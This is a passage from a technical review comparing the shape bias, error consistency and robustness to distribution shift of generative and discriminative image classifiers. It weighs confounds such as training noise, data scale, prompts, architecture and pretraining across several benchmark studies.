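Jaini and colleagues also tried four pictures that people can see in two ways: a drawing that looks like either a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, a rock that resembles a face, a portrait made of vegetables, and a drawing of either a young or an old woman. They gave a generator each picture with a prompt for one reading, such as "an image of a rabbit", and checked whether its reconstruction put the animal or face where people see it, in the same pose.

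Imagen and Stable Diffusion did so for all four pictures, as did Muse, a generator that fills in masked image tokens. Muse replaced Parti in this test because Parti cannot edit images directly. Muse performed at about chance when Jaini and colleagues tried to use it as a classifier, so a model can pass the illusion test without being able to recognise objects by the same method.

This is weaker evidence than the 17 datasets. The test used only four pictures, the researchers judged the results by eye, and some of the pictures are famous enough that the generators may have seen them in training. The prompt also supplies the interpretation, so the test shows that a generator can fit either reading to the picture, whereas a person can discover both without a hint.

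### What cue-conflict images measure

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, so the texture cue covers more of the image than the shape cue. Tartaglini and colleagues tested how much this matters by adapting a procedure from child psychology:

1. Show the network an anchor image, a second image with the same shape, and a third with the same texture.
2. Compare the network's internal features for the three images.
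3. Count a shape choice if the second image is closer to the anchor than the third is.

They then faded the background texture to white in steps, and every model's shape bias rose. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet went from 2% to slightly above 50%, while CLIP and another vision transformer reached 70% to 80%. The networks had not changed, so the original texture bias came partly from the pictures.

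Their procedure also had a problem, because even a ResNet-50 with random weights showed a strong shape bias, possibly because the shape match covered the same pixels as the anchor. With new shapes in random positions, the untrained network fell to chance, while the trained ResNet-50, CLIP and the other vision transformer chose shape more often than their untrained versions did. The trained networks had evidently learned something about shape, though their shape bias was generally lower than with familiar objects.

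The background effect extends beyond the few models in that study. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture consistently raised shape-bias scores across 86 networks.

The human scores may be too high as well. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons showing each category's outline, which could have steered them towards shape when they were unsure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They replaced the icons with words and removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs, so no image contained conflicting answers. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into 36 squares and shuffled them.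 People kept 98% of their accuracy without the texture and 76% with the squares shuffled.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning the parts and contours of an object, rather than on texture. The comparison depends on how strongly each cue is suppressed, and shuffling 36 squares may do more damage than moderate smoothing. Most of their images were also ones that a ResNet-50 already classified with confidence. The gap between people and the network on shuffled images is harder to dismiss, because both saw the same images.

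Kim and colleagues found that people often cannot tell what the textures in cue-conflict images are. They asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture. Agreement among them, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they could not recognise some of the textures.

The scoring adds further distortions. When convolutional networks could choose from all their ImageNet labels, they named the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%, on average. When Kim and colleagues limited the choice to preselected categories, as the standard test does, the figures were 20% and 30%. This change alone raises the shape bias, the share of shape answers among those that match either shape or texture, from 16% to 40%. Papers also differ in how they average shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual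 diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, usually reports the median of the shape biases for separate categories.

A network's shape bias can even rise as its accuracy falls. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Their benchmark avoids the ratio problem by showing shape and texture in separate images and scoring how highly the network ranks the right label for each. Sensitivity to both cues, measured this way, fell along with numerical precision.

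Imagen's result withstands some of these objections. Imagen named the shape on 84% of all the images, so its 99% figure does not come from only a few recognisable pictures. But the choice of pictures still affects how large the gap between Imagen and other models looks.

Shape bias also does not measure causal understanding. A cue-conflict image has two sources, such as a photograph of a cat and the texture of elephant skin, and both helped to cause its pixels. People prefer the answer "cat", but a model can give that answer without knowing how the image was made. Shape is not the core feature in every task, either. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did, which makes sense when the labels include fields and residential areas. And the test does not vary the background, so a classifier could name the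 shape every time and still use grass to recognise cows.

### How precise is error consistency?

Error consistency depends on accuracy as well as on which images are hard. In the example with 80 and 70 correct answers, κ could not exceed 0.74 even if the model failed on every image that the person did. If either makes no errors, κ is zero whatever the other does. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a model's average error consistency with the people in model-vs-human can be at most 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 0.67. Above that accuracy, a more accurate model must become less consistent with people. ViT-22B therefore loses some error consistency by being more accurate than people are, whereas Imagen's accuracy is almost the same as theirs.

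The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated its uncertainty by resampling the answers and recalculating the scores. For a single pair of classifiers with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. Averaging over many people and datasets narrows the interval, but when Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 52 discriminative models, each model's interval still overlapped its neighbours' in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier and images on which accuracy is around 75%.

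The gap between people and models was large enough to remain after this reanalysis, which did not include Imagen. Jaini and colleagues report single numbers of 0.31 for Imagen and 0.28 for CLIP, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

A model can also have a stronger shape bias without making more human-like errors. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture with different mixtures of generative and discriminative objectives. Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share, and the best mixtures reached nearly 70%, but error consistency with people was highest at an intermediate mixture.

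### Vision-language models

Wolff and colleagues tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large open version of CLIP, on the model-vs-human datasets. They then repeated the test after removing fine detail from the pictures.

| Images given to OpenCLIP | Shape bias | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, then enlarged | 91% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
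| Blurred | 96% | 0.72 | 0.37 |

With blurred images, this discriminative model matches the human averages for shape bias and accuracy. Its error consistency is higher than Imagen's but still below the 0.43 found between people. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that scored best on these same datasets, which could inflate the result. But a filter based on separate measurements of human contrast sensitivity gave an error consistency of 0.365, so the choice of blur probably matters little.

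The blur changes only the input. With the same weights, the network has a shape bias of 60% on one version of the images and 96% on another, so we can't judge from either figure alone how well it represents objects. Wolff and colleagues argue that Imagen resembles people largely because of its small input rather than its generative training.

Caption-trained models also came close to people in other tests. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP kept 76% of its accuracy on pictures cut into 36 shuffled squares, the same as people, and was the closest to them overall of the 12 models. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all three OpenCLIP models they tested on their own benchmark, but in only one on the cue-conflict images. Language may be part of the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to the training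 of image classifiers shifted them from texture towards shape on a small cue-conflict set. None of these experiments tested chat models that accept images, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude.

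## Is the robustness due to the generative objective or to noise, data and architecture?

Imagen differs from a ResNet-50 in much more than its training objective. It learned from noisy images rather than clean ones, from 860 million images rather than ImageNet's 1.3 million, and from captions rather than class labels. Li and colleagues therefore caution that earlier findings on shape bias and corrupted images may reflect extra training data, or a diffusion-specific resistance to perturbed inputs.

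### Diffusion noise

Jaini and colleagues noticed that the images Imagen and Stable Diffusion reconstruct while classifying usually lack texture. Noise hides fine detail before it hides outlines, so a network trained to remove noise may come to rely on outlines. Across 60 models, shape bias rose with accuracy on blurred images, which accounted for about a third of its variation (correlation 0.59).

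To test the idea directly, they trained a ResNet-50 to classify noisy ImageNet photographs. They mixed each photograph with noise using the formula from diffusion training, drawing ᾱ uniformly between 0 and 1. The network never had to remove the noise or model the image.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
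| Noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Training with noise raised the network's shape bias by 36 points without a generative objective, but barely changed its accuracy under shift. Adding noise at test time raised the shape bias further but made the network much less accurate. So noise can give a discriminative network much of a generator's shape bias, but in this test it did not raise accuracy to the roughly 0.7 that Imagen and Stable Diffusion reached.

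The noisy network trained for 300 epochs and the ordinary one for 90, so longer training may explain some of the rise. The drop in accuracy may also be overstated, because the ResNet-50 was apparently tested on only one noisy copy of each image, whereas a diffusion classifier averages its errors over many noise draws.

Parti reached a shape bias of 92% without diffusion noise, but it was only about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 under distribution shift, so noise could still matter for accuracy.

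Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compared a diffusion objective with label prediction while keeping the noise and the encoder design the same. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist adversarial changes and pushed each classifier's internal features towards those of a frozen "teacher" network. The classifier labelled 64.09% of attacked images correctly when the teacher was a diffusion model's encoder. When the teacher was an encoder trained to predict labels from noisy images, the figure was 62.62%, which was worse than the 63.35% with no teacher.

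Huang and colleagues conclude that the generative objective produces the useful features and that noisy inputs alone are not enough. But the diffusion teacher also had the advantage of receiving each training image's label, which an encoder that predicts labels presumably did not receive. The result also concerns adversarial attacks, and Li and colleagues point to evidence that resistance to these attacks does not carry over to natural distribution shifts.

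### Web-scale data and captions

More training data can make a discriminative model much more accurate under distribution shift. In Jaini and colleagues' results, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an out-of-distribution accuracy of 0.559, while a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images reached 0.677, almost as high as Stable Diffusion's 0.689. Data could therefore explain most of Stable Diffusion's accuracy advantage over the ordinary network. But the extra data hardly changed how closely the ResNet-50's errors matched people's, with an error consistency of 0.211 compared with 0.208 for the ordinary network.

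Web-scale data also makes it hard to say what counts as a shift. Sketches and paintings are new to a model trained only on ImageNet photographs, but they are common on the web. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues checked how many test images would have passed the filters that Stable Diffusion's developers applied to its training data. Only 3.4% of ImageNet's test images would have passed, and the researchers infer that such test sets are far from the model's training data. But most of those images fail because they are smaller than 512 × 512 pixels. About 84% pass the filter for visual appeal, so the model may well have been trained on many similar pictures at a larger size.

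Captions may contribute too. Jaini and colleagues tested two CapPa models, which learned to caption images from 9 billion image-text pairs. Both had a stronger shape bias than most discriminative models but a weaker one than the three text-to-image generators. Jaini and colleagues take this as a sign that generative modelling may help. But a captioner models the text given the image, so it classifies with p(y|x) and does not model the pixels. Its shape bias could just as well come from the captions or the amount of data.

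The text encoder is easier to rule out as an explanation, because Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same one as the discriminative model OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the two models on Winoground. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". A model gets credit for an item only if it picks the right caption for both images. Stable Diffusion scored 38.5% and OpenCLIP scored 33.0%, while guessing would score 25% on average.

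*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) looked for biases in the same two models. In one test, the models had to name the colour of one of two fruits in a picture. The diffusion classifier was right 21% of the time and gave the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, while OpenCLIP's figures were 11% and 87%. The diffusion classifier was also better at matching shapes, sizes and temperatures to objects. It was much worse with materials (7.9% against 25.9%), although the paper's text says it did better in every added category.

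The diffusion classifier did worse on the two other biases that Fathi and colleagues tested. It lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when they changed the backgrounds of photographs from 20 classes. It was also more easily misled when a caption was wrong about a small object but right about a large one. As in Clark and Jaini's colour test, large regions count for more in the score, which would also give weight to backgrounds, since they often fill most of a photograph.

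This is direct evidence against claim (a), that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts, at least for this model and this kind of shortcut. The text encoder cannot explain the difference, but the two models still differ in architecture and training images.

### Prompts

CLIP's shape bias depends on the wording of the labels, even when the network's weights stay the same. With the single prompt "a bad photo of a [class]", the shape bias is 80%. Combining 80 different wordings lowers it to 57% and raises out-of-distribution accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71.

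Jaini and colleagues gave each generator only the single prompt. When CLIP gets the same prompt, the generators lead it in shape bias by 12 to 19 points rather than 35 to 42. But their lead in accuracy looks larger, because CLIP is much less accurate with one prompt. It is unknown how much other wordings would change the generators' scores.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, studied prompts in vision-language models, where a language model reads an image encoder's output and answers questions about the picture. The models they tested included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. On multiple-choice questions about cue-conflict images, the models' shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74%, compared with about 60% for CLIP and 96% for people.

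They also had a language model search for prompts that would push the answers towards texture or shape. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts moved the shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images, so the same prompts might have a different effect on new ones. Prompts that asked for texture generally had more effect than prompts that asked for shape. People's shape bias also changed with instructions, falling from 96% to about 70% when they were told to ignore shape.

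Adding a language model did not consistently increase shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their own image encoders and found a significant difference in only four. Two of those were more shape-biased than their encoders, and two were less.

### A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet

The cleanest way to remove the data confound is to train every model on the same images. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues did this with DiT, which learned only from ImageNet. DiT takes a class label instead of a caption, so the comparison also avoids any effects of a text encoder or prompt.

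On ImageNet-A, DiT was far more accurate than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. At a resolution of 256 × 256, it scored 77.5% on ImageNet and 20.0% on ImageNet-A, while ResNet-101 scored 77.7% and 4.7%. DiT's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy above the trend for discriminative models, was 15 to 25 percentage points across its two resolutions. None of the ImageNet-only models in earlier work had shown meaningful effective robustness.

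DiT could do better on ImageNet-A simply because its mistakes differ from ResNet-50's, an advantage that would not extend to other shifts. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so that network scores zero by construction, and networks that make similar mistakes also do badly. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues raise this possibility, and they found no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, or on ObjectNet, where DiT scored 33.9% even at its higher resolution, below ResNet-101's 39.1%.

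Architecture and resolution also matter. ViT-L/32, a discriminative transformer with 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 11.9% on ImageNet-A, so DiT's lead over it is about half its lead over ResNet-101. Raising DiT's resolution to 512 × 512 added 10 points on ImageNet-A but less than two on ImageNet. Data augmentation is unlikely to explain the lead, because DiT's training used only horizontal flips, whereas discriminative classifiers usually train with much heavier augmentation.

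### The VAR classifier

If the generative objective makes classifiers robust, classifiers built from other generative models trained on ImageNet should be robust too. Chen and colleagues tested this on subsets of about 100 classes with their VAR classifier, which predicts an image from coarse to fine.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | ImageNet-A |
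|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 44.0% | 2.0% |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9% | 55.2% | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| Diffusion (DiT) | 90.3% | 53.7% | 38.3% | 16.2% |
| VAR, full system | 89.3% | 34.0% | 33.1% | 10.0% |

The VAR classifier did worse than a ResNet-50 on sketches and renditions, and better only on ImageNet-A. A flow-based generative classifier scored 14.6% on sketches, though it also did poorly on ordinary photographs. Since diffusion was the only generative method that did well on sketches, Chen and colleagues credit its denoising training rather than the generative objective.

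Part of the gap comes from fine-tuning VAR against wrong labels, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 83.3% to 88.7% but lowered its accuracy on sketches from 36.0% to 34.8%. Without fine-tuning, averaging over ten slightly noisy copies of the image features raised the sketch score to 40.4%. That is still 13 points below DiT, and with about 1,000 images per test, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

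The two discriminative models in the table have the same ImageNet accuracy, yet the transformer scores 10 points higher on sketches and 12 points higher on ImageNet-A. Both have the same training objective, though their training recipes may differ. A generative transformer could therefore outperform a ResNet by this much on these tests even if generative training contributes nothing.

### Random token orders

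Sudakov and colleagues reached a different conclusion about autoregressive models. They compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, nearly all of them transformers of similar size, at the same resolution and with 256 tokens per image. Their discriminative baselines include DINOv2, which learns image features without labels and then uses a linear classifier trained with them. These are the results for the largest models on all 1,000 classes (200 for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A):

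| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 82.7% | 48.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 34.5% |
| DiT (diffusion) | 77.2% | 40.2% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| SiT (flow matching) | 69.7% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 31.1% | 53.7% | 10.4% |
| LlamaGen (raster order) | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.0% | 35.9% | 39.1% | 21.0% |
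| VAR | 63.0% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 14.6% | 33.6% | 9.0% |
| VAR, full system | 71.9% | 25.9% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 35.3% | 8.3% |
| RandAR (random orders) | 81.3% | 53.0% | 45.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% | 23.3% |

RandAR, an autoregressive model, was more accurate than DiT on every test. It also beat DINOv2 on renditions, sketches and Gaussian noise, despite slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. Diffusion is therefore not necessary for robustness to these shifts. SiT is also trained on noisy images but scored only 31.1% under Gaussian noise, so that training is not sufficient either.

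DINOv2 did better on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, scoring 45.5% on ObjectNet against 39.7% for RandAR and 32.1% for DiT. Sudakov and colleagues trained their own DINOv2 to keep the training data equal, because the released versions were trained on a larger dataset.

They also trained a smaller RandAR twice, once in raster order and once in random orders. Both versions model p(x|y) with the same architecture, images and tokenizer, so this comparison isolates token order better than the large table does.

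| How the smaller model scores an image | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 70.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| One random order | 67.0% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 11.0% |
| Average of 20 random orders | 76.9% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 14.6% |

A single random order gave no advantage, so the gain comes from averaging. Under any one order, most of the evidence for the label came from a few parts of the object. The order determines which parts, because the label matters less for tokens whose neighbours are already visible. Averaging over 20 orders lets many parts come early, and the whole object then stood out more clearly in maps of the evidence.

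RAR, another model trained in random orders, showed a similar gain. It reached 30.3% on sketches, compared with 30.5% for a RandAR of the same size and 21.6% for a DiT. But raster order was still better than averaging on ImageNet-A. Sudakov and colleagues also did not average the discriminative models' predictions in an equivalent way, for example over 20 partly hidden copies of each image. Some of the benefit may therefore come from combining many predictions rather than from modelling the image.

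Comparing models with similar ImageNet accuracy gives a rough idea of effective robustness. The smaller RandAR, trained with added noise, scored 78.0% on ImageNet, close to ResNet-152's 78.3%, but it did better than the ResNet on all five shifts, including a 10-point lead on sketches. A discriminative transformer of the same size as RandAR scored 80.3% on ImageNet. It did worse than RandAR on renditions but slightly better on Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and ImageNet-A, so much of RandAR's lead over the ResNet could be due to architecture.

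Sudakov and colleagues trained RandAR with noise added to the image features before the tokenizer converted them into tokens. They also trained the smaller model without noise for comparison. Adding noise raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.9% to 78.0% but left accuracy on the shifted tests about the same, going from 46.9% to 46.3% on renditions, 40.9% to 40.6% on sketches, and 14.6% to 14.5% on ImageNet-A. The noise was mild enough to leave the decoded images almost unchanged, so the experiment does not show what heavy diffusion noise would do. It also did not include the Gaussian noise test, where training with noise seems most likely to help.

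Chen and colleagues' explanation could still be right in a broader form. Sudakov and colleagues show that RandAR's objective, averaged over all orders, equals that of masked diffusion, which restores randomly hidden tokens. So DiT and RandAR both learn to restore damaged images, DiT by removing noise and RandAR by filling gaps, whereas VAR and raster-order models always get the same kind of context. The robustness may come from training with many kinds of partial information, which a discriminative network could also get if its training images had random parts missing.

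None of these image experiments changes only the objective, from p(y|x) to p(x|y), and then measures accuracy under natural shifts.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with and without noise (Jaini and colleagues) | Objective, architecture, images | Training length, averaging over noise draws |
| Diffusion and label-predicting teachers (Huang and colleagues) | Encoder design, noisy inputs | Natural shifts, access to the label |
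| Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP (Fathi and colleagues) | Text encoder | Training images, image architecture |
| DiT and discriminative models (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues) | Training images | Architecture, augmentation, how ImageNet-A was selected |
| VAR, DiT and discriminative models (Chen and colleagues) | Training images | Architecture, tokenizer, discriminative fine-tuning |
| RandAR, DiT and DINOv2 (Sudakov and colleagues) | Training images, resolution, approximate size | Training recipe, number of predictions averaged |
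| Raster and random orders (Sudakov and colleagues) | Generative objective, architecture, images, tokenizer | Whether averaging would help a discriminative model as much |

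## How do generative image classifiers fare on spurious-correlation benchmarks?

The ImageNet tests measure how well classifiers handle sketches, noise and unusual photographs, but they do not isolate a particular shortcut. Four other image benchmarks come closer to doing so, because researchers know which spurious attribute misleads the classifier in two of them and how the source of the images changes in the other two.

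| Dataset | Task | What changes at test time | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | The background no longer matches the type of bird | Accuracy in the worst of four groups |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Blond men, rare in training, count as much as any other group | Accuracy in the worst of four groups |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | The slides come from a new hospital | Accuracy at that hospital |
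| FMoW | Use of a building or piece of land, from satellite images (62 categories) | The images come from later years, and each region counts separately | Accuracy in the worst region |

On Camelyon17, the likely shortcuts are traces of how each hospital stains its slides and collects its samples, but a low score does not show which trace caused the errors. On FMoW, a classifier may also score low in a region because the buildings there are harder to recognise.

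### Diffusion models against ResNets

For each dataset, Li and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and compared it with discriminative ResNets of three sizes. They tried 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for the ResNets and left the diffusion model at the default settings for generating images. All the classifiers started from random weights, although the network that compresses images for the diffusion model was pretrained.

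They chose settings and checkpoints by accuracy on in-distribution validation images, weighting each label equally. Choosing by worst-group accuracy would have required knowing the shift in advance, and engineers often don't know it.

They also tested three discriminative methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts:

- Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and has a second focus on the examples that the first gets wrong.
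- Just Train Twice trains a network for a few epochs, then trains another on data in which the examples with high loss appear more often.
- Class rebalancing samples each label equally often.

The table gives worst-group or shifted accuracy, with in-distribution accuracy in brackets.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2% (88.8%) | 50.5% (92.4%) | 78.3% (95.2%) | 27.5% (51.1%) |
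| Learning from Failure | 28.9% (86.4%) | 34.0% (90.8%) | 66.3% (90.5%) | 31.0% (49.6%) |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% (88.1%) | 42.1% (91.9%) | 65.8% (88.1%) | 31.8% (52.1%) |
| Class rebalancing | 31.6% (90.8%) | 68.9% (94.1%) | 78.3% (95.2%) | 26.1% (39.3%) |
| Diffusion classifier | 79.4% (96.8%) | 69.4% (91.2%) | 90.8% (98.3%) | 35.8% (62.8%) |

The diffusion classifier has the highest shifted accuracy on all four datasets, but its lead varies by competing method. On FMoW it is 8.3 points ahead of standard training and 4 points ahead of Just Train Twice. On CelebA it is almost 19 points ahead of standard training but only half a point ahead of class rebalancing. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's roughly 20,000 test images as they are in training, there are about 170 of them, so a half-point lead amounts to about one photograph.

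A class-rebalanced network is also the fairer comparison on CelebA, where only about 15% of the faces have blond hair. As Li and colleagues describe it, the diffusion classifier picks the label with the lowest denoising error and does not multiply by the prior. It therefore treats both hair colours as equally common, much as a rebalanced network does. This favours the rarer label, which improves accuracy on blond men and can lower average accuracy. Some of the 19-point lead may come from ignoring the prior rather than from better features.

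The largest gap is on Waterbirds, where the ResNet did poorly even on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set. Bird and background match in about 95% of the training images, so a classifier that recognised only the background, but did so perfectly, would score about 95% on such images. The ResNet scored 88.8%, so with only 4,795 training images it had apparently not fully learned even the shortcut. Its 32.2% accuracy in the worst group therefore probably reflects a shortage of data as well as reliance on the background.

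### Which gains count as effective robustness?

Li and colleagues also plotted each model's accuracy under distribution shift against its in-distribution accuracy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the diffusion classifier beats the ResNets on both measures but lies on the same trend line, so it has no effective robustness. Its 47-point lead on Waterbirds, the largest in the table, is about what the trend predicts for a discriminative network with the same in-distribution accuracy.

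On CelebA, the diffusion classifier has lower in-distribution accuracy but higher worst-group accuracy than standard training, which places it above the trend between the two. Li and colleagues also see possible effective robustness on Camelyon17, though the results there are noisy.

The evidence for these trends is uneven. Each ResNet point comes from a separate training run, while the diffusion points are checkpoints from a single run on each dataset. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and much of their training, so they can't show how much a second run would differ.

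Diffusion classifiers trained from scratch were also above the trend for discriminative models on Living-17 and Entity-30, and the effect was much stronger on Entity-30. In these classification tasks, each class's test images show different subtypes from its training images, such as other breeds of dog. For this comparison, Li and colleagues took the discriminative results from the benchmark's original paper, which included networks with stronger augmentation and adversarial training.

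Diffusion classifiers can also overfit. On Waterbirds, the denoising loss on validation images eventually rose, and classification accuracy fell as it did. The quality of generated images was a less useful guide to accuracy than this loss. An early CelebA checkpoint already had 90% class-balanced accuracy, although the face it generated had obvious flaws.

### Model size and the image encoder

The diffusion model is about 15 times as large as the ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped, but moving to ResNet-152 did not.

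Li and colleagues conclude that model size does not explain the diffusion classifier's robustness. Their results make that likely, but they did not compare models of equal size, and even a ResNet-152 has less than a sixth of the diffusion model's parameters. Among the diffusion classifiers, the effect of size varied by dataset. A larger model did better on FMoW, both in distribution and under shift, while on Camelyon17 a smaller model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large.

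The pretrained image encoder is a more serious complication because it learned from other images how to compress each 256 × 256 image to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell. To remove this advantage, Li and colleagues replaced the encoder with principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises each 8 × 8 patch by the four patterns that account for most of the variation in that dataset's patches.

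Replacing the diffusion classifier's pretrained encoder with PCA lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%. PCA also did better on CelebA. Li and colleagues conclude that the pretrained encoder does not consistently help. That is fair across the three datasets, but on Waterbirds the encoder accounts for almost 18 points of the classifier's 47-point lead over the ResNet. Even without the encoder, the classifier's worst-group accuracy there was nearly twice the ResNet's.

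### The same benchmarks with transformers

In 2026, Sudakov and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the datasets, leaving out Waterbirds. They used transformers in two sizes for both kinds of classifier and followed the same rule for choosing checkpoints. The discriminative classifiers were vision transformers trained from scratch, with results averaged over three runs. The generative classifiers were the diffusion model DiT and the autoregressive model RandAR, and they trained RandAR in both raster and random token orders.

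They also tested σ-stitching, a loss from *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that discourages a discriminative network from producing very large margins on some examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy or accuracy under distribution shift, first for the smaller model, then for the larger one.

| Classifier | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.2%, 35.9% | 58.1%, 53.8% | 13.7%, 14.0% |
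| Class rebalancing | 42.6%, 45.3% | 57.8%, 54.3% | 13.9%, 13.0% |
| σ-stitching | 46.1%, 41.9% | 66.7%, 67.7% | Not reported |
| DiT (diffusion) | 60.1%, 59.6% | 58.6%, 52.5% | 28.1%, 27.4% |
| RandAR, raster order | 57.2%, 59.4% | 64.7%, 50.1% | 20.5%, 18.9% |
| RandAR, random orders | 60.0%, 63.9% | 78.3%, 76.3% | 27.6%, 27.3% |

The CelebA result is well supported. Every generative classifier scored at least 57% in its worst group, and no discriminative one scored above 46.1%. Class rebalancing did not close the gap this time, so the treatment of the prior cannot fully explain it. General accuracy cannot fully explain it either, because the larger RandAR with random orders and the larger network with σ-stitching had almost the same in-distribution accuracy (92.0% and 92.2%) but worst-group accuracies of 63.9% and 41.9%.

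On FMoW, most of DiT's lead over the vision transformer seems to reflect a weak baseline. DiT's worst-region accuracy is about twice that of standard training, but its in-distribution accuracy is also nearly twice as high, at 57.1% against 31.0% for the smaller models. The vision transformers learned the task badly from about 77,000 training images. Li and colleagues' ordinary ResNet reached 51.1% in distribution and 27.5% in the worst region, almost the same worst-region score as DiT's.

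On Camelyon17, diffusion gave no clear advantage. The smaller DiT was 0.5 points ahead of standard training and the larger one was 1.3 points behind. The larger DiT classified 99.5% of images from the familiar hospitals correctly, but at the new hospital it was barely better than guessing between tumour and normal tissue, which would score about 50%.

RandAR with random orders did much better, but its raster-order version did not, so the generative objective alone cannot explain the lead of 14 to 26 points. A discriminative network with σ-stitching also beat DiT at both sizes, by 8 and 15 points.

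### Why the results on Camelyon17 disagree

Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier scored 90.8% at the new hospital, while the smaller DiT scored 58.6%. The discriminative results differ a great deal too:

| Objective | U-Net or ResNet | Smaller transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, standard training | 78.3% | 58.1% |
| Generative, diffusion | 90.8% | 58.6% |

On Camelyon17, the discriminative score differs by 20 points between the studies and the diffusion score by 32. Both differences are larger than the 12.5-point gap Li and colleagues found between the two objectives. Their ordinary ResNet also matches the best transformer result, RandAR's 78.3%. Kasa and colleagues object that evidence for shortcut avoidance often doesn't separate the effect of classifier type from that of architecture, and these results show how much that can matter.

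One possible reason is that a ResNet and the diffusion model's U-Net both rely on convolutions, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. That may suit tissue, where cells can appear anywhere. But the studies also differ in training. Sudakov and colleagues trained DiT for 300,000 steps and RandAR for 150,000, using random crops for both to reduce overfitting, and added noise to RandAR's image features. Li and colleagues used an off-the-shelf training pipeline for their diffusion model and searched a much wider range of settings for their discriminative networks.

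Chance may also contribute to the 32-point difference. When in-distribution accuracy is above 99%, many checkpoints perform almost equally well on the validation images, but their accuracy may differ widely on images from a new hospital. Training each diffusion model several times would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of run and checkpoint. The pretrained encoder is an unlikely cause, since Li and colleagues' classifier did even better without it.

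### Pretraining, group labels and last-layer retraining

Training from scratch makes the comparison cleaner, but engineers rarely build image classifiers that way. They usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet or a larger collection, which helps a lot on a dataset as small as Waterbirds.

| Classifier on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet from scratch | 32.2% |
| Pretrained networks, standard training | 60.0% to 73.8% |
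| Diffusion classifier from scratch | 79.4% |
| Pretrained network, group DRO | 90.6% |
| Pretrained network, last layer retrained on balanced groups | 91.1% |

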